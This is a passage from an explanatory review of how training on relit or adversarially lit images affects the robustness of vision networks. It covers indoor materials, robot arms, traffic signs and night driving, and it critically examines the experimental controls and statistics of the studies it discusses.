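$$\text{there is an } x' \in \mathcal{S}(x) \text{ with } d(x', \tilde{x}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a distance such as the mean squared error, and δ is the largest error allowed. Suppose two pixels of the real photograph have the values 0.80 and 0.30, and the closest picture in the set has 0.72 and 0.37. The squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.0049, so the mean squared error is about 0.0057.

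That is close to the average for the test scenes, 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 8% of the range even in the best match a search found. These pictures were small, 125 by 187 pixels, and the error rises to 0.009 at 500 by 750. Wong and Kolter proved that training the autoencoder better lowers an upper limit on this error, but the limit reaches zero only in an ideal case that real networks may never attain.

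The requirement also allows an attack set to include unreal light, as long as it leaves out no real light. A set of all possible pictures would therefore satisfy it perfectly. Wong and Kolter accept this because they would rather have an attack set that is too large than one that is too small.

The excess could be large. A random draw typically changes each of the 256 numbers by about one standard deviation, for a total length of about √256 = 16. An adversary is limited to a similar length, 17, but can put all of it into a single direction, 17 standard deviations from the centre. Few real rooms are likely to have light like that. At the full radius, the worst-case pictures begin to show dark shadows over parts of the scene.

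### Naming materials in 30 new scenes

The task was material segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel as fabric, plastic, paper or another material. Wong and Kolter trained the network in four ways and tested each version on 30 new scenes. The table gives percent accuracy on the real photographs, then under worst-case light within each of three radii.

| Training | Real photographs | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
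|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs, varied light | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst-case light from the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Adversarial training improved performance under real light by 4.5 points compared with training under a single light. Training with lights drawn at random from the same set gained 4.3 points, so searching for the worst light added only 0.2. Training on real photographs taken under varied light helped more, gaining 8.0 points.

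Under attack, the adversarially trained network overtakes the one trained on real variety. It leads by 8.3 points at the full radius, though much of that lead comes from light far outside the usual range. At the radius that covers half of the real changes, it leads by only 1.4 points.

Choosing the network with the lower carry-over bound would have been a mistake here. The bound on error for real photographs is 64.6% plus η for the adversarially trained network and 72.9% plus η for the network trained on real variety.

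Wong and Kolter give no error bars, and 30 scenes is a small sample, even with many lights per scene. The 0.2-point gap between worst-case and random training is too small to show that either is better. The 3.5-point gap in favour of real photographs is more convincing, but a different choice of scenes could shrink it.

Unsurprisingly, the real photographs gave better results. The autoencoder learned from the same collection, so it can only interpolate between lighting conditions that the photographs already show, and it adds errors of its own. Those errors could hurt training on this task. A sharp highlight is one of the few signs that a surface is plastic and not paper, and if the decoder smooths it away, the training picture no longer matches its label.

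The abstract's claim that training on learned sets improved accuracy on non-adversarial data is true of a different experiment, which used small photographs damaged by blur, fog, compression and the like. Adversarial training on a learned set gave 90.3% accuracy on damaged images, against 87.7% for training on the damaged images themselves. Random draws gave 90.5%, so the search added nothing there either. The learned set probably did better there because blur or compression can be imitated patch by patch. To relight a room, the decoder has to work out the room's shape from one photograph.

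Wong and Kolter also trained a network whose answer provably stays the same under any relighting within some radius. The network gives its most common answer over many random relightings. Its accuracy on real photographs was 30.7%, below that of the network trained under one fixed light, and the guarantee extended to ε = 7.35 for only 12.4% of the photographs.

### Five hundred photographs of oranges

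Liu and colleagues reported a far larger benefit in 2018. They trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, and added 100 rendered images to the 50,000 training images. In one version, the renderings had random lighting. In another, they used the differentiable renderer to search for lighting that fooled the current network, repeating the search in every pass through the data.

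For the test, the team photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The results are averages over five trained networks:

| Training | Accuracy on 500 orange photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 renderings, random light | 40.4% |
| With 100 renderings, adversarial light | 65.8% |

All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the extra images seem to have cost nothing.

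According to the paper's appendix, every rendering showed an orange. The team placed 3D models of oranges on five plain backgrounds, from black to white, and rendered them from ten directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs of oranges, so the renderings made that category a fifth larger.

Every test photograph also showed an orange, so a network that answered "orange" to everything would have scored 100%. The trained networks didn't do that, or they would have failed the ordinary test. But they could have learned a narrower rule, such as answering "orange" for any round object on a plain background. This would greatly raise their score on the laboratory photographs and hardly affect their score on the ordinary test, because few of its photographs look like that.

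The starting score suggests that light wasn't the only difficulty. A network that was 77% accurate on ordinary photographs scored 4.6% on the oranges, which were also taken with another camera and framed differently. Training on any pictures of oranges in a similar setting might have helped, whatever the lighting. Liu's team could have checked this by adding the same 100 renderings with the light unchanged. Testing the networks on photographs of apples and tennis balls under the projector would have shown how often they mislabeled other objects as oranges.

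The comparison between random and adversarial light is better controlled, since both versions included 100 rendered oranges, but it still has two problems. First, an image that the network misclassifies has a high loss, so it pushes the weights toward the answer "orange" harder than an easy image does. This could strengthen the network's tendency to answer "orange" as well as its resistance to changes in light. Second, the limits on the light differed. Random lighting shifted each coefficient by up to 0.5 in either direction, while the adversarial search took steps of 0.05 until the network failed, and stopped after 30 steps so that it couldn't turn the lights off.

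The difference in limits probably doesn't explain the advantage of adversarial changes over random ones. If each adversarial search starts afresh and every step has a length of 0.05, the search can change the lighting by at most 1.5 in total. Random lighting typically changes the 27 coefficients that matter most by a combined 0.29 × √27, which is also about 1.5. Early in training, when a few steps were enough to fool the network, the adversarial changes were much smaller than the random ones.

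### Why the two tests disagree

Searching for the worst light added 25.4 points in Liu's experiment and 0.2 in Wong and Kolter's. The difference may be partly due to how each team generated its random lights. Wong and Kolter drew theirs from a distribution fitted to real photographs, so the random pictures already resembled the test. Liu's team shifted every coefficient independently, which produces many lights that are harmless or unlike anything in the test.

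The number of images matters too. When a network trains on nearly a thousand scenes, with lighting drawn afresh each time, it gets plenty of difficult light by chance. If there are only 100 renderings, it helps a great deal to use them all on light the network can't already handle.

Liu's network also had more room to improve. It began with 95% of the photographs wrong, while Wong and Kolter's began at 37.2% accuracy. Even training on real photographs under varied light raised that accuracy only to 45.2%, so no relighting method could have gained very much. Repeatedly giving the same answer also can't raise the score much when the correct answers include many materials.

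Wong and Kolter's test is a much better guide than Liu's for someone deciding how to train a model for ordinary rooms, because it used real scenes, many labels and a comparison with real relit photographs. Liu's result shows that rendered light can help with real photographs, but the 65.8% isn't a measure of resistance to lighting.

### Faces under controlled lamps

Face recognition would suit this kind of test. A researcher could train two recognizers on portraits relit with the nine lighting coefficients from the face attack, choosing the coefficients at random for one and adversarially for the other, and then test both on photographs of people under known lamps.

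The Extended Yale Face Database B has photographs of each person under 64 lamp positions. *Local Sliced-Wasserstein Feature Sets for Illumination-invariant Face Recognition* (2022) trains on the database's mildly lit faces and tests on progressively harsher ones. Most methods did well on the milder test sets, so only the harsher ones could show whether training on relit images helps. In the harshest set the people are hardly visible, so a failure there may only reflect the lack of light.

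Hou and colleagues used photographs from the Yale collection to train their relighting program on strong lamp light. When they compared relit faces with real photographs, they also checked whether a face recognition network responded to both in the same way. That check is useful for training images, but it doesn't show whether a recognizer trained on them would make fewer mistakes. A single studio lamp in the dark is also a poor substitute for office lighting.

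### What the camera passes on to a robot

Most of the recent indoor tests use robot arms, and they show a complication that a collection of photographs can hide. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four robot control models in a room at about 520 lux and again at 45 lux, a change anyone would notice. The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light.

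The models may have contributed little to this result, because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically and average image brightness fell by only 3% on one and 19% on the other. With 40 attempts in each light, the true change in success could also be anything from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *RoboLight*, using a curtained box with eight programmable lamps. When they halved the light, a robot arm trained to stack three cubes succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, down from 14. It succeeded in 2 when they dimmed only the right-hand lamps by half, and in 8 when they halved the blue part of the light. The arm often closed its gripper beside a cube. Dimming the right-hand lamps raised its average error in locating the red cube from 12 to 27 millimetres.

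Camera exposure probably explains the contrast. Jin and Yang's team set a fixed exposure during calibration, so the images the model received showed the full effect of any change in the lamps. Training on darker and brighter images may therefore do little for a robot whose camera already corrects for brightness, though such a camera can't correct for a change in the direction of the light.

### Training robot arms on artificial light

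The curtained box also allows a form of relighting with very small errors. Light adds up, so if a pixel receives 0.2 from the left lamp and 0.3 from the right, it receives 0.5 with both on. *RoboLight* mixes two recordings of the same movement, with pixel values stored as amounts of light, to produce a third lighting condition, including its shadows and reflections.

Arms trained on mixed recordings succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts across three tasks, against 40 of 60 for arms trained under the real light. Training under real light did slightly better, as it did for Wong and Kolter, but 60 attempts are too few to rule out chance. The team could have run a worst-case search over the lamps' strengths, with no faulty renderer to exploit, but didn't try it.

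Relighting ordinary recordings is harder. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the shapes and materials in the first frame of a recording, rendered that frame under new light, and used a video model to apply the new lighting to the remaining frames. They trained a robot arm on 200 real recordings and 60 relit ones, then tested it under six unfamiliar lights. The tests, which also covered other training methods, totaled about 1,000 attempts.

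The reported average gain over training without relighting is 38.75 percentage points. That figure averages two scores, one for reaching the object and one for finishing the task. Reaching improved by about 66 points, but finishing rose only from 9% to 20%, although the same arm finished 60% to 85% of attempts in its original light. The trained arm often hovered just above the object with its gripper open.

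The team also relit the recordings to imitate the six test lights, which it had measured beforehand. This is a sensible way to prepare a robot for a known room, but it gives little evidence of how the robot would perform in light that nobody has measured. The quality of the relighting mattered too. With IC-Light in place of the team's own method, the arm never finished a task under any of the six lights, and its average score was about 3 points lower than with no relighting.

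*Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025) reports larger gains. The method rebuilds a scene in 3D from photographs and renders new recordings with varied light and object positions. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded in over 80% of attempts on average across five real lighting conditions, well ahead of policies trained with random colour changes. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, because these policies learned from 3,200 generated recordings, compared with 1,800 for the policies trained without lighting changes and 200 for those trained only on real recordings.

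A model can also improve under new lighting without training on lighting changes. *RoboAug* (2026) varies the backgrounds in a robot's training images, with no artificial changes to the lighting, and teaches the model to distinguish relevant objects from their surroundings. On one task, it succeeded 75% of the time under unfamiliar lights, compared with 30% for an earlier method. A robot that ignores the background presumably also ignores shadows there. A fair test of lighting training should therefore include a model trained on just as many altered images, but with the lighting unchanged.

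### Changes that go too far

Watanabe and colleagues kept the random changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but stopped changing the hue, so that their robot would not learn to ignore colour. Success on the colour task in ordinary light rose to 95.0%, compared with 78.8% for the model trained without any such changes. Under the harmful spotlight, success was 88.8%, compared with 37.5% when the training also changed the hue.

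If the instruction is to pick up the red ball, a picture in which that ball has turned blue isn't equivalent to the original and doesn't belong in the perturbation set. Excluding such pictures didn't help every model much. The larger π0.5's success rate in ordinary light rose only from 47.5% to 51.3%, and most of its failures still came from taking the wrong ball.

None of these tests on real robot arms trained a model on lighting found by a search. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this in simulation, using an evolutionary search to adjust the position, size and strength of a bright glow. Training π0.5 on the worst cases cut its failure rate under optimized light from 12.3% to 6.3%, while its failure rate in normal light rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

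Before the training, random glows made π0.5 fail only 5.0% of the time, so there were few such failures to prevent. If both changes in the failure rate are real, the training prevents 6 failures per 100 attempts in the worst light and adds 1 per 100 in normal light. It would reduce failures overall only in a room where more than one attempt in seven took place in light as bad as the optimized glow.

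## Whether the training helps outdoors by day

Outdoors, the light on a traffic sign depends on the sun's position and on what blocks it. When the sun is due south and 60 degrees above the horizon, a vertical sign facing south gets cos 60° = 0.5 of the light it would get if it faced the sun directly. At 20 degrees the fraction is 0.94, although the sunlight itself is weaker because it crosses more air. Thick cloud blocks the direct beam, so the light comes from the whole sky, may be a tenth as strong, and casts hardly any shadow.

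If the sun is behind the sign, only the sky and the ground light its face, and a camera that sets its exposure for the bright sky records the sign as a dark shape. A low sun can also shine into the lens and cause glare. Under a tree, each small gap between leaves projects a round image of the sun, about 5 centimetres wide if the leaves are 5 metres away. Natural shade therefore often contains soft bright spots, which look more like the circles of light in Hsiao's attack than the triangles in Zhong's.

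Several of these changes usually happen together. When it rains, clouds dim the light, rain wets the sign and leaves drops on the lens, and the camera adjusts its exposure. Training on relit images often covers only one of these changes.

In 2020, Robey and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to real photographs of house numbers and German traffic signs.

### Sorting photographs by brightness

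Robey's team sorted the photographs by average pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN collection, counted as dark below 60 and bright above 180. For German signs, the limits were 40 and 170. The team says it chose these limits somewhat subjectively. The networks were trained on labelled dark photographs and were then tested on bright ones.

These photographs are unedited, so the differences in brightness are real. The average pixel value of a sign rises at least fourfold. Because image files store light on a compressed scale, that corresponds to roughly 24 times as much light reaching the sensor.

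But a photograph's average brightness depends on what it shows as well as on the light. Suppose white digits with a pixel value of 230 cover a fifth of a photograph, and the rest is a black wall with a value of 15. The average is 58, so the photograph counts as dark. With the values swapped, a photograph of black digits on a white wall in the same light averages 187 and counts as bright. Some of the test may therefore have measured whether a network trained on pale digits can read dark ones.

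Sorting the German signs by pixel value has a similar problem, since a blue sign has a lower average value than a white one in the same light. Robey's thesis says the dark signs were photographed at night and the bright ones by day, but the sorting used only pixel values, so some of the dark signs may have been in daytime shade, as in Hsiao's tests.

### Learning the change without pairs

Wong and Kolter had photographs of the same room under different lights. Robey's team had only unpaired sets of dark and bright photographs, so it used MUNIT, an image-translation network that needs neither paired images nor labels.

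MUNIT describes each picture with two sets of numbers. The content code is supposed to hold what the picture shows, such as the digit and its position, and the style code holds the rest, including the brightness. Each pile has its own encoder, which produces the codes, and its own decoder, which turns codes back into a picture. To brighten a dark photograph $x$, the program keeps its content code $c(x)$, replaces its style code with new numbers δ, and uses the decoder for bright photographs:

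$$G(x,\delta) = D_{\text{bright}}\big(c(x),\,\delta\big)$$

The training has three requirements. Encoding and then decoding a photograph must return nearly the same photograph. Encoding a translated picture must return the codes used to produce it. A separate network, trained to tell translated pictures from real ones, must fail to do so.

MUNIT learns whatever differs between the two sets of images, whether or not the difference comes from lighting. If bright images of house numbers more often show white walls, it may learn to change the color of walls. The labels also stay correct only if the content code preserves the digit.

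The new style code has two numbers for images of house numbers and eight for traffic signs. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 when MUNIT is trained, but Robey's team kept each one between −1 and 1 when training the classifier. Only about 5% of eight-number codes drawn from the bell curve fall entirely within those limits, so the traffic-sign classifier may have been trained on a narrow part of what MUNIT had learned.

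### What each method scored

The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network labelled correctly. The contrast tests sort photographs into two groups by the difference between their largest and smallest pixel values. ADDA is an existing method that trains a network to produce similar internal features for both groups.

| Change from training to test | Ordinary | Pixel noise | ADDA | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 draws | All 3 draws |
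|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 52.2 | 70.9 | 69.5 |
| German signs, dark to bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 64.8 | 50.4 | 48.3 |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| German signs, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 14.7 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

On bright photographs, training on relit pictures clearly beat ordinary training, by 22 to 40 points for house numbers and 8 to 25 points for signs. Using gradient ascent to find harmful light for the training worked much worse than choosing the light at random for bright house numbers, but much better for bright signs.

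Part of the gain comes from using bright photographs in training. The ordinary networks and those trained on pixel noise had only dark ones, while MUNIT learned from unlabelled bright ones. ADDA used the same bright photographs, and on house numbers it gained about 30 points, compared with 40 for the best relighting method. On signs it did worse than ordinary training, so access to bright photographs isn't enough by itself.

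The table lacks a much simpler control, in which every photograph is rescaled to the same average and spread of pixel values before it reaches the network. This would cancel most uniform changes in exposure without any relighting, and it might have closed much of the gap.

Adversarial training on pixel noise raised accuracy by 6 points on bright house numbers and lowered it by 6 points on bright signs. This may not have been a fair test of the method, because the noise in Robey's thesis could change a pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, nearly ten times the usual limit. A dark sign has an average pixel value below 0.16 on that scale, so noise this strong could hide its symbols completely.

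### Different scores in the thesis

Robey's thesis (2024) includes a version of the same work with different scores, which it doesn't present as corrections. For German signs, the limits for dark and bright are the same as in the 2020 paper:

| Training on dark German signs | Bright signs, 2020 paper | Bright signs, thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3 | 65.0 |
| Pixel noise | 34.7 | 67.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.8 | 74.8 |
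| Worst of 10 draws | 50.4 | 79.1 |
| All draws (3 in the paper, 5 in the thesis) | 48.3 | 82.0 |

Relighting helps in both versions, but the methods rank in the opposite order. Gradient ascent leads by 14 points in the paper and comes last of the three in the thesis. So the strongest result in favour of worst-case training outdoors by day depends on details of the experiment. The thesis used only the ten most common sign types, which probably made the task easier, and its MUNIT had two style numbers rather than eight.

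The thesis also gives two different accuracies for the ordinary network, around 50% in the text and 65.0% in the table. The table may show the best score at any point in training, as the thesis says another of its tables does. If so, all the scores in this table are somewhat too high, because a user without labelled bright photographs couldn't know when to stop training.

### Several changes at once

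Robey's team also combined two translators, one for brightness and one for contrast. In one test, networks trained on photographs that were dark or high in contrast had to read house numbers in photographs that were both bright and low in contrast, which look washed out, as they might in glare or haze. Ordinary training scored 13.6%, close to guessing among ten digits, and training on three random draws scored 49.9%. When the test photographs were bright and high in contrast, the scores were 54.9% and 67.2%. All of these photographs were real, but nobody recorded why they looked that way.

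The tests that combined brightness with weather used a program to alter ImageNet photographs. Relighting training raised accuracy from 50.3% to 58.8% with brightness and fog, and from 53.3% to 58.3% with brightness and snow. These gains are weaker evidence about real weather, because computed fog covers the whole scene in a regular way and doesn't wet the road.

Another synthetic test is closer to what happens when a camera lets in too much light. Robey used a brightness translator trained on German signs to train classifiers on a different dataset, CURE-TSR. On artificially overexposed signs, classifiers trained with gradient ascent scored 72.8%, against 66.0% for ordinary training. Those trained with methods based on random draws scored between 65.9% and 66.6%, about the same as ordinary training.

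### The missing test on shaded signs

Retraining on random shadows made sign recognizers harder to attack. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether it also helped with the shadows of trees and lamp posts, which would make it more useful to most drivers. They tested the retrained networks only against their own attack and on a set of signs from which they had removed the dark ones.

Filtering by average lightness doesn't remove every shaded sign. If a sign has an average lightness of 180 and a shadow with $k = 0.43$ covers half of it, the average falls only to about 129, still above the team's limit of 120, so the sign stays in the test. The signs counted as clean, on which retraining hardly changed accuracy, may therefore include some that are partly shaded. Without a separate score for those signs, we can't tell whether retraining helped with them.

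Robey's thesis has a related test with artificial shadows. CURE-TSR includes signs with dark stripes drawn across them at five levels of severity. All the networks trained on signs with no stripes or the faintest ones, and the relighting methods also used a translator that had learned to add faint stripes. The scores on darker stripes were:

| Severity | Ordinary | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 draws | All 5 draws |
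|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 3 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 80.6 |

Training on all five draws gains 4.2 points on the darkest stripes but loses 2.5 points on the mildest. On a road with only these two levels of shadow, the training would reduce errors overall only if more than 37% of the shadows were at the darkest level. Gradient ascent, by contrast, gives small gains at the middle levels and none at the darkest.

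Mazhar and Kober (2021), in *Random Shadows and Highlights*, add random dark and bright regions to training images. They report that this makes models more robust to changes in lighting and reduces overfitting, and they recommend it for all learning systems that use images. The losses on mild stripes are a reason to test the method on real, ordinary shade before adopting it so widely.

The closest match to the missing test is *Shadow Augmentation for Handwashing Action Recognition* (2024), a study from a different field. It tests whether adding artificial shadows to real training images helps a classifier in shadowy conditions. The artificial shadows have four fixed shapes and one level of darkness. A network could learn to ignore those four shapes without learning to ignore shadows in general, so a study of signs would need more varied shadows.

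No published study seems to compare sign recognizers with and without shadow training on naturally shaded signs. Such a study could start with the photographs that Zhong's team removed, since its code is public. A better version would photograph each sign in shade and again in sun a few minutes later, with the camera in the same place. It would compare at least four ways of training:

- ordinary photographs only
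- photographs darkened evenly, by as much on average as the shadows darken them
- photographs with random shadows, including soft edges and leaf patterns
- photographs with the worst of ten random shadows

The evenly darkened photographs serve as a control, because shadow training also teaches a network to recognize darker signs. If training on these photographs helps just as much, the network didn't need to learn the shape of the shadow.

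The study would also need many different signs. Suppose shadow training corrects 30 mistakes among 1,000 shaded signs and causes 10 new ones, a net gain of 20 signs. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6. With 100 signs, the same rates would give 3 corrections and 1 new mistake, which could easily be due to chance.

### Driving models trained on harmful styles

A car also has to recognize the road, pavements and other vehicles. Semantic segmentation networks do this by labelling every pixel. Researchers often train them on pictures from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which take very little work to label, and then test them on photographs from real cities.

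AdvStyle brings worst-case training to this task. As the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains, it treats the mean and spread of an image's values as adjustable parameters. The program first finds harmful settings for them and then uses these settings to alter the training pictures. For one colour channel, the change is

$$x' = \sigma_{\text{new}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu_{\text{new}}$$

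where μ and σ are the channel's old mean and spread. Applied to red, green and blue, this gives the attacker six numbers.

The mean and spread of each colour channel, six numbers in all, can describe some changes in daylight. Halving both the mean and the spread halves every pixel value, as if only about a fifth of the light had reached the camera. Raising only the mean adds a haze like glare, and changing the three colours separately can imitate orange sunlight. But the attack applies the same formula to every pixel in a channel, so it can't imitate a change in the sun's position or shade over half the road.

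It is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from light, because a real street differs from a game in its buildings, textures and cameras as well as its lighting. *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (2025) includes AdvStyle in its comparison on real road scenes, but reports averages that combine all these differences.

Averages can also hide very uneven results. *Do We Need Perfect Data?* (2025) lists scores for FSDR, a 2021 method that also trains on the game. The scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 as a perfect match. FSDR averages 32.8 over five collections, but it scores 44.8 on Cityscapes, a set of photographs from German cities, and only 24.8 on ACDC, a set taken in adverse conditions.

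Realistic light in the training images may not be the main reason the training helps. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) repaints game images in the style of other pictures, chosen without an adversarial search. Varied artistic styles worked better than styles matched to the driving scenes, and using many styles helped more than reusing a few. Few paintings have the light of a real road, so the benefit probably comes largely from making colour and texture unreliable, which forces the network to use shape.

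To isolate the effect of light, researchers could train one network with the full range of styles and another with changes only to exposure and the colour of daylight. They could then test both on images of real streets, scoring clear and overcast days separately. BDD100K, one of the usual test sets, already has weather and time-of-day labels for many of its images.

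## Whether the training helps at night

Dimming a daytime photograph doesn't turn it into a night photograph. In a street scene, the sky is usually the brightest part by day, when the lamps are off, but at night the lamps are brightest and the sky is nearly black. A single brightness curve can't produce this reversal, because it keeps the brighter of two pixels brighter.

Dimming also leaves out most of the sensor noise of a real night photograph, because it shrinks the noise along with the pixel values.

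Artificial light differs from daylight in colour and direction. Old sodium street lamps give off almost only orange light, so a blue car and a black car can look alike. Headlights shine from close to the camera, which flattens the shading on nearby objects, and they leave everything beyond their reach dark. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024), a method for simulating night, therefore uses 60 photographs of a grey card under outdoor lamps to get the colours right, and about 1,000 daytime street scenes with the light sources marked. *LiDSeg* (2026), which presents a network for labelling streets in bad weather, adds that night scenes contain little fine detail to recover.

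Shops close and pavements empty after dark, so a set of night photographs differs from a daytime set in content as well as lighting.

### Learning a harmful darkening

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity Min-Max*, prepared networks for the night without using any night photographs. They trained a darkening network $D$, which turns a daytime photograph $I$ into a dark one, and a recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of features $F(I)$ before naming what it shows. The objective is

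$$\max_{F}\;\min_{D}\;\; \text{sim}\big(F(I),\,F(D(I))\big)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. The inner minimum looks for the darkening that changes the features most. The outer maximum trains the recognition network to give the daytime and dark pictures the same features. This resembles adversarial training, but the search lowers the similarity of features instead of raising the loss, so it needs no labels.

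Without limits, $D$ could make every picture black. The recognition network would then produce the same list of features for every darkened picture, whatever the original showed. It could reach perfect similarity only by producing that list for every daytime photograph too, and then it couldn't tell a dog from a car.

Luo's team prevents this by adding penalties to the training of $D$. The exposure penalty is the average gap between each pixel's brightness and a target brightness drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. A network that always produced black would have a penalty of about 0.25 on average. Another penalty discourages changes of colour, including the orange cast of a street lamp.

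The smoothness penalty applies to the map that sets how strongly $D$ darkens each pixel. If the settings of two neighbouring pixels differ by $x$, the penalty is the square of

$$\max(\alpha - |x-\alpha|,\; 0)$$

With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.0025 for a difference of 0.05, 0.01 for a difference of 0.1, and zero for 0.2 or more. It therefore suppresses small ripples but allows a sharp jump at the edge of an object, where real light often changes abruptly.

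The darkening replaces each pixel value $x$ with $s x^2 + (1-s)x$, eight times in a row, where $s$ is the strength for that pixel. With $s = 0.2$, a value of 0.5 falls to 0.16 after the eight steps. $D$ can only darken pixels, so it can't add the light of a lamp to a scene.

### One search instead of many

Luo's team first trained $D$ against the original daytime network, which stayed frozen. They then froze $D$ and trained the recognition network. With this method, they searched for harmful light only once and did not look for new weaknesses in the retrained network. When they tried alternating between training the two networks, accuracy on night photographs was about 2 percentage points lower, which they attribute to the difficulty of keeping the networks in balance.

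In the second stage, the target brightness is between 0 and 0.2, with random variation between pixels and between patches. The recognition network learns to label both the daytime and the darkened photographs correctly and to give them similar features. To make the features similar, the team compares them with those of a second copy of the network, which slowly follows the first. Maximizing the cosine similarity directly worked less well, because the features can then drift toward being the same for every picture.

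### What the search added on real night photographs

The main test uses CODaN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of everyday objects, with 10,000 daytime photographs for training and 2,500 night photographs for testing. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) assembled it from three older collections, including ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*. The day and night photographs therefore probably differ in framing and background as well as light.

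Luo's team trained the small network ResNet-18, then removed or replaced parts of the method. In the table, "worst-case term" means training $D$ to make the features differ, and "matching term" means training the recognition network to make them alike.

| Training | Accuracy on night photographs |
|---|---|
| Daytime photographs only | 53.32% |
| Fixed reduction in brightness, with matching term | 57.96% |
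| Fixed gamma darkening, with matching term | 63.96% |
| Learned darkening, neither term | 64.08% |
| Learned darkening, matching term only | 64.56% |
| Learned darkening, worst-case term only | 64.88% |
| Learned darkening, both terms | 65.87% |

The full method gains 12.6 points. Removing the worst-case term lowers the gain by 1.3 points, so about 90% of it doesn't depend on searching for harmful darkness. Without the matching term, the worst-case term adds only 0.8 points.

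Even the 1.3-point difference may be partly due to chance. Lengyel's team trained the same kind of network three times on the same collection, and its night accuracy varied by about 1 point between runs. With that much variation, the difference between two three-run averages would typically be off by about 0.8 points.

The choice of darkening curve matters much more. Gamma darkening, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power, beats a plain reduction in brightness by 6 points. With a power of 3, a pixel at 0.8 falls to 0.51 and one at 0.4 falls to 0.06, so the first goes from twice to eight times as bright as the second. A plain reduction would keep the ratio at two. Real night scenes also tend to have a few bright areas and large dark ones, which may be why gamma works better. The comparison slightly favours both fixed methods, because the team tried several settings for each and reported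 the best score.

Luo and colleagues accept that their darkened pictures don't look like real night scenes, but argue that the pictures only need to affect the network's features in a similar way. On one measure, the distance between the features of day photographs and real night photographs fell from 0.020 to 0.014 after training, so most of the gap remained.

### Labelling streets after dark

The method also improved the semantic segmentation of street scenes, which is usually scored by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score divides the number of pixels the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to the class. If a network labels 100 pixels as pavement, 80 of them correctly, and the real pavement covers 120 pixels, the score for pavement is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80) = 57%. The final score is the mean over all classes, so a rare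 class such as "train" counts as much as "road".

Luo's team started from RefineNet, a 2017 network, trained on 2,975 daytime photographs from Cityscapes. They tested it on 151 night photographs from Dark Zurich and 50 from Nighttime Driving:

| Method | Dark Zurich | Nighttime Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime training only | 30.6 | 34.3 |
| Best of six brightening methods | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Colour-invariant layer | 34.5 | 41.2 |
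| Worst-case darkening | 40.2 | 44.9 |

Gains of about 10 points on two separate collections are good evidence that training with artificial darkening helps on real streets at night. They aren't evidence that the worst-case term helps, because the ablation above covers only CODaN. A plain gamma curve might have produced most of the improvement here too.

The method also helped a network find daytime photographs of the place shown in a night photograph. The network's score rose from 85.0 to 90.4 out of 100, almost the same as the 90.5 of the best older method in the comparison, which was trained on night photographs.

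### Building the correction into the network

The colour-invariant layer in the table comes from Lengyel and colleagues, who changed the network instead of the training images. It is the network's first layer, and it measures how sharply brightness and colour change from place to place, then divides this by the local brightness. Suppose a pixel at 0.8 sits next to one at 0.4. Their difference, 0.4, divided by their average, 0.6, is 0.67. If the light falls to a tenth, the pixels become 0.08 and 0.04, and the ratio is still 0.67.

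The division amplifies noise. An error of 0.01 changes the ratio by about 0.02 in the bright picture and by about 0.17 in the dark one. Blurring the picture slightly before measuring the edges averages out some of the noise but also removes detail, so training sets how much the layer blurs.

Lengyel's team also tried layers that ignore shadow edges or the colour of the light. These remove more of the effects of lighting than the layer that corrects only for brightness, but they did worse on night photographs, probably because they discard information that the network needs.

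In Lengyel's experiment, the brightness layer raised night accuracy on CODaN from 48.3% to 59.7% and slightly raised daytime accuracy. In Luo's experiment, the same layer raised night accuracy from 53.3% to 60.3%. The two experiments used the same kind of network and the same dataset, yet their starting scores differ by 5 points, which is several times the gain from the worst-case term. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore a poor way to judge which method is better.

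### Brightening the picture instead

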